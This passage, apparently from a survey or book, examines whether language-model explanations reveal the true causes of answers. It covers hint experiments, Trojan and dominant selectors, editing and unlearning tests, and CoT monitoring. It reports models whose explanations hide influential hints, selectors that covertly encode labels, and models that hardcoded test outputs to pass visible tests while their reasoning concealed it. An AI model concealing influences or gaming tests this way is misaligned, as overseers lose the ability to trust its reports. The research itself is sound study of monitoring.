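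In 2025, researchers tested whether models could find the flaw in chains of thought written by R1-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model. A hint had led each chain of thought to a wrong answer, and the text never mentioned the hint. A much smaller model consistently found nothing wrong. Frontier models too often agreed with the flawed reasoning, even though they could easily answer the original questions. Every text argued for a wrong answer, so the models that found no flaw had missed one. The researchers describe these as a few informal tests, so the results don't give a reliable failure rate.

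A cruder method, a classifier that saw only how often each word occurred, did better. It could tell hinted from unhinted texts with 65% to 75% accuracy, depending on the set-up. The hinted texts contained fewer words of doubt and backtracking, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "maybe". So a hint can leave traces in the text other than a bad argument. However, the classifier had to learn from examples that the researchers had already labelled, which someone with a single explanation doesn't have. It also detects only that a hint was probably present, not which one.

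People have trouble even telling which sentences in a model's reasoning depend on which others. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen3-32B's reasoning about simple maths problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as depending on the deleted one. Eighty people then tried to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose deletion had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

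The participants didn't necessarily misunderstand the maths. They were probably looking for premises, while the test measured whatever affected the next sentence. In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and it depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting that remark made the model start its next step differently. Deleting one statement of a fact, however, may change nothing, because facts in these texts often appear more than once, including in the problem itself. A reader who wants to know how the model produced the text needs to know which sentences affected later ones, and following the argument doesn't reveal that.

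### How much one explanation tells a reader

Return to the simpler shop example, in which the model writes e₁ with probability 0.8 when the hint is present and 0.3 when it isn't. The owner's nephew typed the prompt, and she thinks it as likely as not that he included the professor's opinion. After reading e₁, she should put the probability of a hint at

P(hint | e₁) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

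The answer A adds no evidence, because the model gives it 95% of the time after e₁ with or without the hint. So her probability that the prompt contained a hint has risen from 50% to 73%. This is weak evidence, about as good as the output of a word-frequency classifier that is right 70% of the time on both kinds of text. If she had initially thought that only one prompt in twenty contained a hint, e₁ would have raised her probability from 5% to 12%.

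Even this calculation uses the rates 0.8 and 0.3, which aren't in the explanation and which someone can learn only by running the model many times under both conditions. With those rates, the owner would learn far more from repeated runs than from reading the explanation closely. If she ran the nephew's prompt five times and got e₁ every time, the probability of a hint would rise above 99%.

A reader who can see the hint and knows the subject may do much better on the related question of whether the hint mattered. Karvonen and colleagues had a Claude Opus model read Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions containing hints and predict whether removing the hint would change each answer. It predicted a change in 75% of the cases where the answer did change and 10% of those where it didn't. They note that the unchanged answers were more often correct, which likely made the task easier.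 A reader who knows the right answers can treat a wrong one as a sign that the hint mattered, but someone who asked the question because she didn't know the answer can't.

### Whether the hint was necessary

Suppose the nephew admits that he included the hint. The owner knows both rates exactly, and she wants to know whether the model would have written e₁ without it. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl studied this kind of question in 2000. They call the quantity she wants the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred.

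Suppose the model is run 100 times with the hint, and each run is repeated without the hint using the same random draws. The model writes e₁ in 80 of the runs with the hint and 30 of the runs without it. Let b be the number of pairs in which it writes e₁ both times.

- b is at most 30, because only 30 runs produce e₁ without the hint.
- b is at least 80 + 30 − 100 = 10, because groups of 80 and 30 can't fit into 100 runs without overlapping by at least 10.

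The hint was necessary in the other 80 − b runs that produced e₁, which is somewhere between 50 and 70. As a share of the 80 runs in which the owner would see e₁, that gives

50/80 = 0.625 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ 70/80 = 0.875.

In general, if the rate is p₁ with the hint and p₀ without it, the lower bound is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, or 0 if that fraction is negative. The upper bound is (1 − p₀)/p₁, or 1 if that fraction exceeds 1.

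More runs of the same experiment won't narrow the range, since the calculation already treats both rates as exact. The uncertainty is about how the random draws turn into text. For example, a program could draw a number u between 0 and 1 and write e₁ if u is below 0.8 with the hint, or below 0.3 without it. Every draw that produces e₁ without the hint also produces it with the hint, so the probability of necessity is 0.625. Another program could follow the same rule with the hint but write e₁ without it if u is above 0.7. Only draws between 0.7 and 0.8 then produce e₁ in both conditions, and the probability is 0.875. Both programs write e₁ at the same rates, so a reader couldn't distinguish them by their explanations.

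Someone who controls the software could save the random draws and repeat the run without the hint, which would show whether e₁ needed the hint in that program. If the model always picks the most probable token, there are no draws to save and a single rerun is enough. The owner can't do this because she has only the text. If she doesn't know whether her nephew included the hint, she has to multiply the bounds by 0.73, so the chance that there was a hint and that e₁ needed it is between 0.45 and 0.64.

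### When the reader sees only a summary

So far the reader has at least had the text that the model wrote before answering. Several current models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, show only a summary of their reasoning. Write r for the full reasoning and s for the summary. The arrows are now

x → r → y, and r → s,

along with any direct route from x to y. The reader sees s and y, and r joins the hidden part.

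This makes omissions even less informative. Suppose the full reasoning mentions an influential hint half the time and, as before, never mentions one that had no influence. Starting from even odds, a reader who finds no mention in the full reasoning should lower the probability of influence to 33%. If the summary keeps only six in ten of those mentions, finding none in the summary lowers it to just 41%. (These rates are illustrative.)

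The summary s also has no effect on the answer y, because the model computed y from r. Even a perfectly accurate summary therefore only describes the explanation. A reader who checks whether s is coherent is partly checking how well it was written. The summary may omit an error that the model silently corrected in r, and a tidy summary would probably also omit the hesitations that helped the word-frequency classifier.

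## Models that select text first and answer from it

In chain of thought, a hint can change the answer directly, bypassing the stated explanation, which makes the hidden reason hard to study on its own. Some older models prevent this bypass by design. A select-predict model has a selector network, which picks words from the input, and a predictor network, which receives only those words and gives the answer. The selected words serve as the explanation. Preventing the bypass does not remove the problem of hidden reasons, although many researchers treated these models as free of it for several years.

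### Why the design seemed to guarantee faithfulness

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained the two networks together, without examples of good selections. Training rewarded correct answers based on short, connected pieces of text.

The selector produces a mask h = m_s(x), a list with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. The predictor then computes

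y = m_p(h ⊙ x),

where h ⊙ x is the input with the dropped words blanked out. This blanked text is the explanation e, so the causal graph is x → e → y, with no arrow from x to y.

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) called such explanations faithful by construction because the predictor received no other text. The paper's version, FRESH, trains its parts separately. One network learns to classify the full text, and a score for each word estimates how much that word affected its prediction. The extractor keeps the high-scoring words, and a final network learns to classify from those alone.

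The guarantee is only that a dropped word can't affect how the predictor reads the remaining words. The dropped word can still affect which words remain. In FRESH, for example, the scores that guide the selection come from a network that has already classified the full text.

### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, described two ways a select-predict model can mislead its readers. In one, which they call a Trojan explanation, the selected text carries the answer in a form that a reader wouldn't expect. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) had already given a simple example, in which the selector passes on the last word of a text if the label is positive and the first word if it is negative. The predictor can then get every label right from the word's position alone.

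To look for such codes, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. For Lei and colleagues' model, the classifier was right 59.7% of the time on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and 69.1% of the time on the longer IMDB film reviews. Random guessing would give 50% on both. For FRESH, the figures were only 52.2% and 54.2%. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that these results show only that nothing in the design stops the predictor from using the signal, not that it does. The mask could also reveal something about the label even when the selector picks the right words, for example if happy reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last line.

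*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a much clearer case. A selector had to pick a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit, and the predictor then named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The pixel's position can identify the digit, though its value, usually black or white, can't distinguish ten digits. A 28 × 28 image has 784 positions, which can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3. When the researchers gave the same pixels to a network that had not trained alongside the selector, accuracy fell to 11.4%, about chance.

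A code between selector and predictor can also start by accident. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), Liu, Niu and colleagues had a selector choose a tenth of each beer review without any reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data, while a predictor trained on full reviews got about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of the label, which further training of the selector could reinforce. Part of the 95% is probably memorisation, since that predictor did much worse on new reviews.

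### The dominant selector

The other failure Jacovi and Goldberg describe is the dominant selector. The selector in effect determines the answer from one part of the text, then passes on a different part that will lead the predictor to the same answer. This selection looks normal, whereas a careful reader might notice something odd about one that consists of a single pixel or a full stop.

In an invented example, a film review reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly classifies the review as negative.

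1. The selector reads the whole review. In its training data, "Iran" goes with negative reviews more strongly than "disappointed" does, partly because people also write "not disappointed". The word "Iran" therefore tips the selector towards negative.
2. The selector has learned to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving a country's name as their reason. So it passes on "disappointed".
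3. The predictor sees only "disappointed" and answers "negative".

Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the verdict to positive, even though "disappointed" would still be in the review.

A word that is only a weak sign of a bad review can become a strong one for the predictor, because the selector controls when to pass it on. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 training reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative. Twenty of the 100 also mention Iran, and 18 of those are negative. If the selector passes on "disappointed" only for those 20 reviews, the predictor learns to answer "negative" with 90% confidence when it receives the word, although the word alone would justify only 60%. The other 30 percentage points come from "Iran", which neither the predictor nor the reader sees.

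As in the shop example, the explanation carries an influence without revealing it, but here training also rewards the selector for hiding that influence. Making selections look more like human ones would therefore not fix the problem, which is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg argue against pursuing plausibility.

### A hidden first prediction

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a select-predict model may really be a predict-select-predict model. The selector sees the full text and trains on the same task as the predictor, so it can work out the answer first and choose words to match. In that case, the reader sees only the second prediction, which may do little more than repeat the first.

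Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, showed how to build such a model deliberately. An ordinary classifier reads the full text. The selector then passes the first word to the predictor if the classifier's verdict is positive, or the first two words if it is negative. To hide the trick, the selector can instead pass on the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the verdict. A single network can then learn to imitate the classifier and selector together, and the result looks like a normal select-predict model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a reader who doesn't understand why the selector chose its words is no better off than with an ordinary black box. That goes a little far, since the selection does show which words reached the predictor, but they are right that the selector is the part that needs explaining.

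People found real selectors hard to understand. In the same study, graduate students who knew machine learning saw ten examples of a selector's choices and then tried to match selections to slightly reworded sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, which is close to chance.

Jacovi and Goldberg explain the problem using a distinction from research on how people explain behaviour. *Causal attribution* identifies the steps that led to a decision. *Social attribution* is the purpose people read into those steps, as when they say that someone drank water because she was thirsty. "The selector picked these words and the predictor answered from them" is a correct causal account of a select-predict model. But readers also attribute a purpose to the selection. They may take the selected words for a summary made before any answer was reached, or for evidence gathered to support an answer already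 reached. Select-predict guarantees neither, because the selector may have settled the answer beforehand and then picked words that are neither a fair summary nor anything a reader would recognise as evidence for that answer.

### Predict-select-verify

Their remedy is to make the first prediction openly:

1. The predictor reads the full text and gives its answer, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. The selector picks words h ⊙ x to support that answer.
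3. A check confirms that the predictor gives the same answer from those words alone, m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

This guarantees that the selected text supports the decision, in the sense that the text alone is enough for this predictor to reach it. The selector cannot influence the answer, because the answer comes first. The method also avoids the loss of accuracy common in select-predict models. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results in which these models usually made more errors than similar models that read the full text. Lei and colleagues' model, for example, made 22.65% more errors on SST-2.

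In return, the method no longer presents the selected text as the cause of the answer. The explanation is only the weaker, true claim that this text alone gets the same answer. Predict-select-verify is a form of predict-then-explain, so the input affects the answer only by the direct route, and the selected words may leave out the ones that mattered most. Suppose the predictor reads the Iran review and answers "negative" because of "Iran". If "disappointed" alone also gets the answer "negative", the selector can offer that word and pass the check. Jacovi and Goldberg correctly say that their method makes dominant selectors impossible, but a reader would still not learn about "Iran".

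Many selections can pass the check, including trivial ones such as the word "nice" for a positive review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest asking why the model gave one answer *rather than* another. In one case, their model classified a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, the model classified the story correctly. Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought back the error.

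Zheng and colleagues object that the check runs the predictor on text with gaps, which a predictor trained on complete sentences may handle arbitrarily. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly dealt with this by including randomly masked texts in the predictor's training. The larger disagreement is about order, since Zheng and colleagues want the explanation to come before the prediction, which requires understanding the selector.

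### Later work on selection models

Jacovi and Goldberg's measurements describe models from 2016 to 2020, and later researchers have found ways to prevent much of what went wrong in them. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers both failures. A selection is *encoding* if knowing that the selector chose these words says more about the label than the words themselves do:

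P(label | these words, and the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | these words).

In the Iran example, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.6. With the code that uses the first or last word, the left side is 1 for the correct label, no matter what the word is.

To fix this, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random parts of the input, so that it can't learn a code from the selector. A predictor trained this way would see "disappointed" in all kinds of reviews and give it only 60%. To reach 90%, the selector would have to pass along "Iran" too. On the handwritten digits, the method was 93.8% accurate, and 86.7% accurate with the independent network that had exposed the single-pixel code.

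Other fixes add a network that is trained against the selector. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a third network tries to predict the label from the words left out, and training penalises the selector when that network succeeds. A code in which the selector passes on only the first or last word to signal the label would fail this test because the useful words are left out. Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can still pass the test by sending all the useful words together with the code, while the predictor uses only the code.

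*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) pairs a helpful selector with a hostile one that tries to cause wrong answers, and lets the classifier decline to answer. A hostile selector could pick "disappointed" from a positive review that says "not disappointed", so the classifier couldn't safely answer "negative" based on that word alone. According to *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this work, the helpful selector's choices determine the label in almost all cases if that selector almost always succeeds and the best possible hostile one almost never does. Liu and colleagues also train against an attacker. The attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance, and the selections matched human highlights more closely.

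*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) found that, without countermeasures, selectors built on pre-trained language models were more prone than older networks to choosing text that merely correlates with the label.

Puli and colleagues show that a non-encoding selection contains every informative input used to choose it. This strong result would expose "Iran", but "informative" here means informative about the correct label. If a review began with a random number unrelated to its quality, that number could still determine which of two equally good phrases the selector chose, and the selection would count as non-encoding.

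### What carries over to free-text explanations

Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict networks for e-SNLI closely resemble select-predict models, since their second network also saw only the explanation. The first network could still have chosen a label by a shortcut and written text to match, which is the free-text version of a dominant selector.

Chain of thought has the same hidden step but doesn't restrict what the predictor sees, so it lacks even the limited guarantee of select-predict. Its explanations can also be wrong in more ways. A selector can leave out "Iran" but can't invent a word that isn't in the review, whereas a language model can describe a step that never took place. But free text can describe how a word mattered, which highlighting the word can't do.

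The tests and fixes are harder to apply to free-text explanations, which have no mask to give to a classifier. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the word-frequency classifier that detected hints in R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning. Training on random selections works because every possible selection is a subset of the input, but there is no comparable list of possible free-text explanations. Puli and colleagues did apply their test to language models by looking at which words of a film review a model chose as its explanation, and they found encoding there too.

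Codes like the single pixel may be less of a concern for language models, which learn most of what they know about words from ordinary text. In a select-predict model, the two networks learn together from the label alone, so a full stop can come to mean whatever helps them predict it. But reasoning models also go through training that rewards correct final answers, and to the extent that this training ignores the content of the reasoning, the words in it can take on new meanings in a similar way.

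## How far the explanation determines the answer

In a chain of thought, the model still has access to the question when it answers, so the explanation might settle the answer, influence it a little or make no difference. In the causal model, the size of this effect depends on p(y | x, e), the probability of answer y given prompt x and explanation e. Researchers study this effect by keeping the prompt fixed, changing the explanation and checking whether the answer changes.

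### Editing the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tried four kinds of edits to the chains of thought of a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters. The study used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, mostly three to six sentences long.

- *Truncation*: they cut the text after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer is already the same after one sentence, the later sentences didn't change it.
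- *Mistakes*: another model put an error into one sentence, and the assistant wrote the rest of the text from there. If the model relies on its text, the error should often change the answer.
- *Paraphrase*: a model that couldn't see the question reworded the text. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the exact wording carried information, as in the codes that some select-predict models learned.
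- *Filler*: they replaced the text with rows of dots. If dots helped as much as words, the benefit would come from the extra computation, whatever the words said.

The dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing hardly changed it, so neither extra computation nor a code in the wording explained the benefit for this model. The effects of truncation and added mistakes varied widely between question sets. The table's scores for these two edits are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers made the edit.

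| Questions | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without chain of thought | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

In one algebra problem, the model correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its explanation, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. On logic questions, the explanation often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how much the explanation affects the answer.

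Larger models depended less on the chain of thought. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often after writing a chain of thought than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the larger model could already answer many of the questions without one.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may have ignored its text, or it may have used the text when it was there and gone back to the question when it wasn't. In the apples problem, a capable model could copy the 9 from its written steps, yet still work out 9 from the question if someone deleted them. Getting the same answer after the deletion would show that the model didn't need the steps, but it could still have used them when they were there. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to determine the model's internal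 reasoning.

If altering an explanation changes the answer, the explanation had an influence, but it may still omit something important. Zaman and Srivastava ran a version of the filler test on cases where a hint had changed the answer but the explanation never mentioned the hint. Replacing the explanation with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% for the larger models when black squares marked the suggested option. When the hint gave the answer in a line of metadata, the larger models almost always kept the hinted answer without their explanation, except for one model on one dataset. A hint that states the answer can apparently influence the model's answer without the explanation.

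### Harder questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how difficulty changes the influence of the text. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three steps, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Over 21,238 continuations, the final answer became wrong in:

- 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the model's accuracy was 86.5%;
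- 22.3% on MMLU, where its accuracy was 74.8%;
- 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where its accuracy was 57.9%.

The errors were altered numbers and operations for the school maths problems, and false statements in words for the other questions. Jia and Mu tried both kinds of error on an easy and a hard maths task to separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of error.

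| Inserted error | School maths | Hard multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9% wrong | 64.5% wrong |
| False statement in words | 6.5% wrong | 18.6% wrong |

In a regression on all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%. On hard arithmetic, however, the kind of error made a difference of 46 percentage points. The pooled figure does not show this, partly because altered numbers did slightly less harm than false statements on two other hard tasks. Jia and Mu consider the results within MMLU their cleanest evidence. The 29 subjects shared the same format and the same kinds of error, and the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

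Difficulty depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets, followed inserted errors more often. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is an exception. It initially got only 20.2% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions right, but an inserted error turned just 16.8% of those correct answers wrong. Jia and Mu attribute this to its reasoning training, which seems to have made it better at checking its steps.

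The rates for the hardest set are probably too high. In a random sample, two human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on school maths. The trend therefore remains but is less steep.

Jia and Mu's test doesn't fully support their claim that the text is "decorative" on easy tasks. After the error in the altered step, the model writes new steps, where it may recalculate the right number and then rely on it. A correct final answer therefore shows that the altered step didn't determine the answer, but the rest of the text still might have. The same applies to the mistakes in Lanham and colleagues' experiment.

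The pattern is partly encouraging for someone monitoring a model, because the explanation seems to affect the answer most on questions the model finds hard. Jia and Mu are less optimistic, arguing that on hard questions the model follows a wrong step before any monitor can intervene. This is a problem only if the monitor has to act while the model is writing. A monitor that reads the finished text before anyone uses the answer would have time to object.

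### When the model settles on an answer

Truncation can show when the text stops changing the answer, but that answer may have become likely inside the model earlier. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in nine models with publicly available weights, on seven benchmarks. After each reasoning step, they used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate states into probabilities for the next token, as though the computation ended there. They counted the answer as settled if the correct one had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated it yet.

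The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement depended more on the benchmark than on the model. It was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a symbolic logic benchmark, but only 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark.

Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was the "confabulated step", where the text continued but the internal signal barely changed. These steps seem to have had little effect on the answer, since replacing their text changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Cutting the text off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step, but this could be partly because such steps come later, after more of the useful text.

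The result is weaker evidence of early decisions than the headline number makes it look. The signal tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model has settled on a wrong one. Li and colleagues also report that 85% of confabulated steps occurred without "premature convergence", their term for a signal that locks onto the answer at least two steps before the text states it. Most of these steps therefore don't seem to be cases of a model deciding early and then writing at length for show.

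A model that settles on its answer early, say after its second sentence, may have done so because of the first two sentences. This helps to reconcile the study with Jia and Mu's. Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where chain of thought improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42, driven largely by the planning set). A text can be very useful and still be a poor guide to when the model reached its answer.

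Reasoning training changed the mix of mismatches. In Qwen2.5-32B, 57.6% of mismatches were confabulated steps and 7.1% were strong contradictions between the signal and the text. In a version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 37.4% were confabulated steps and 28.9% were strong contradictions.

### Removing a step from the weights

Deleting a sentence from the text leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model may simply reconstruct what is missing. To prevent this, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to remove the sentence's content from the weights:

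1. The model writes a chain of thought and answers.
2. For each sentence separately, the researchers briefly train a copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less likely. They change only the part of each layer that earlier work had linked to stored facts.
3. They ask the copy the same question and have it answer at once, with no chain of thought.

Under one test, a chain of thought counts as faithful if removing any one sentence changes the answer. In the shop example, the claim that local shoppers compare prices might be removed from a copy of the chain of thought. If the model then recommended longer opening hours, the claim would count as part of its real basis for recommending price cuts.

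The main danger is that the extra training simply damages the model. Tutek and colleagues checked for this by testing the copies on other questions from the same dataset, and the copies gave the original answer at least about 95% of the time. Their scores on a general exam also hardly changed.

Across four small models and four datasets, unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the chains of thought. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, it did so more often than inserting a mistake did. When the changed models reasoned in writing again, the new text supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of the cases examined, so unlearning affected more than the final answer.

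Tutek and colleagues treat their score as a lower bound. If the answer stays the same, the explanation may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may have had a second way to reach the answer.

Another difficulty is that the copy answers without writing an explanation. The test therefore measures whether the knowledge in the explanation supports the answer the model gives without one, rather than how much the explanation influences the answer. Tutek and colleagues use only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without an explanation, but two different processes can produce the same answer. The test also can't cover problems that a model gets right only when it writes out the steps.

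An explanation can have a serious omission even if removing one of its steps changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested explanations that didn't mention a hint, although the hint had changed the model's answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, in at least half of the cases they could test, the explanation contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

### Three conditions, with formulas

Jia and colleagues, whose three requirements came up with the shop example, wanted measures that work on any task without a specially designed hint. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer (x, e and y in the causal graph). The requirements are:

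- *sufficiency*: H(A | C) is low;
- *completeness*: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0;
- *necessity*: A depends causally on C.

H(A | C) is the entropy of the answer given the chain of thought, or how uncertain the answer remains after someone reads the text:

H(A | C) = −Σ p(c) Σ p(a | c) log₂ p(a | c).

The inner sum runs over answers and the outer one over texts. I(P; A | C) is the amount by which that uncertainty falls when the reader also sees the prompt:

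I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C).

Necessity has no such formula, because establishing it requires changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes, not just observing texts and answers.

Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by having a separate model predict the answer from the text. For the other two conditions, they try two methods. One blocks the model's access to either the prompt or the chain of thought when it produces the answer, and measures how much the answer probabilities change. The other measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's internal representation, then calculates how much of that sensitivity comes from the prompt and how much from the chain of thought.

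To validate the measures, one study compared two models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, so a good measure should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The sufficiency measure and the sensitivity measures all rated it as more faithful.

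One measure ranked the two models in the opposite order. Blocking access to the chain of thought changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than the other model's, which would mean that Qwen3-8B needed its chain of thought less. This is possibly because the hint was still in the prompt, so a model without its explanation could return to the hinted answer directly. The blocking measure of completeness was also erratic when a model was almost certain of its answer. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the sensitivity measures.

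This validation is weak because it compares only two models, and a useless measure would put them in the right order half the time. It also tests the measures against whether the text mentions the hint, which the three conditions don't require.

Jia and colleagues treat an unmentioned hint as a typical failure of completeness. As the shop example showed, this is right only if the hint affects the answer directly rather than through the text. It does in their illustration, where the hint changes the answer while the text stays nearly the same. But Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints often act partly through the text, so counting unmentioned hints doesn't measure completeness.

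I(P; A | C) can be close to zero even when a hint has a substantial direct effect on the answer. Suppose half the prompts in the shop example contain the professor's opinion, and that this hint can affect the answer directly. After e₂, which argues against price cuts, the hint raises the chance that the model recommends them from 5% to 25%. Yet I(P; A | C) is only 0.024 bits, compared with about 0.98 bits of uncertainty about the answer before the explanation is known. The value is small because it is an average over all cases, and in most of them the explanation already predicts the answer well.

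### Training the answer to depend on the text

Jia and colleagues also tried to strengthen the link from text to answer during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and an update adjusts its weights to favour the ones that earned a reward. Their four methods leave the answers and rewards alone and alter only the update:

- the *update mask* stops the answer from reading the prompt while the update is calculated;
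- the *gradient mask* lets the answer read the prompt but prevents the update from reinforcing that connection;
- the *CoT gradient* lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the change in the weights;
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying on it directly works less well.

In the first experiment, a small Gemma 3 model trained on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, its accuracy levelled off near 75%, it followed wrong hints more and more, and its text seldom contained the hinted number. All four methods made the number appear much more often. The CoT gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong.

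In a second experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. Instead of fixing the code, many wrote a table of the expected outputs. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never revealed this cheating. It often did with three of the methods, but not with the gradient mask. The cheating continued in every case.

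In the third experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. The CoT gradient didn't make the model follow hints less often, and it didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary problems. But when the model trained with the CoT gradient followed a hint, its text included the hinted value about 90% of the time, and its rate of explicitly acknowledging the hint held steady. Under ordinary training, both became rarer.

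These results are promising, particularly the last, because the model had not trained on hints. But the mention rates may overstate how often a reader could learn of the hint from the text. In the arithmetic experiment, a text counted as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted number, so a calculation that arrived at that number would count even if it didn't indicate that the number came from the prompt.

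The masks also block only the direct connection between the prompt and the answer. The explanation's tokens can still attend to the prompt, and the internal states at those positions can carry information to the answer that the words don't express. If changing the prompt still changes the answer while the explanation's words stay the same, the prompt is affecting the answer through something other than those words.

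### Why the model wrote this text

Even if the prompt affected the answer only through the explanation, the explanation would still depend on the prompt, which is the first arrow in the graph. Experiments that edit an explanation start with one the model has already written, so they measure p(y | x, e) but not p(e | x). Jia and Mu say their test covers only the link from the explanation to the answer, not the link from the model's computation to the explanation.

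Such tests would not tell apart models C and H, from the earlier version of the shop example. C writes e₁ because of the rival shops and H writes it because of the professor, but swapping the explanations has the same effect on both models, and both perfectly meet all three of Jia and colleagues' conditions. Unlearning comes closer to testing why a model writes its explanation, because changing the weights can also change what the model writes. But Tutek and colleagues use the sentences in the explanation to choose what to unlearn, and none of those sentences mentions the professor.

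## Finding unstated causes by changing the input

The shop owner can test whether the professor's opinion mattered by running the same prompt without it. Hint experiments do this systematically:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Add a hint that points to a different answer, and ask again.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

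Turpin's 2023 experiments followed this logic. The first two steps measure the hint's total effect on the answer. The third shows what a reader could learn from the explanation. Researchers usually report a mention rate, the share of switched answers whose explanations mention the hint.

### Why one run is not enough

A model that samples its text can change its answer between runs even without a hint. Suppose the shop model recommends price cuts in 10% of runs without the hint and 20% with it. If an experimenter does one run without the hint and one with it, the chance of seeing a switch to price cuts is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the hint had no effect, that chance would still be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. As many as half of the switches could therefore have happened without the hint.

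These chance switches also distort the mention rate. If half the switches happen by chance, and the model mentions the hint in 60% of the cases where the hint caused the switch and in none of the others, the measured rate is 30%.

The number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

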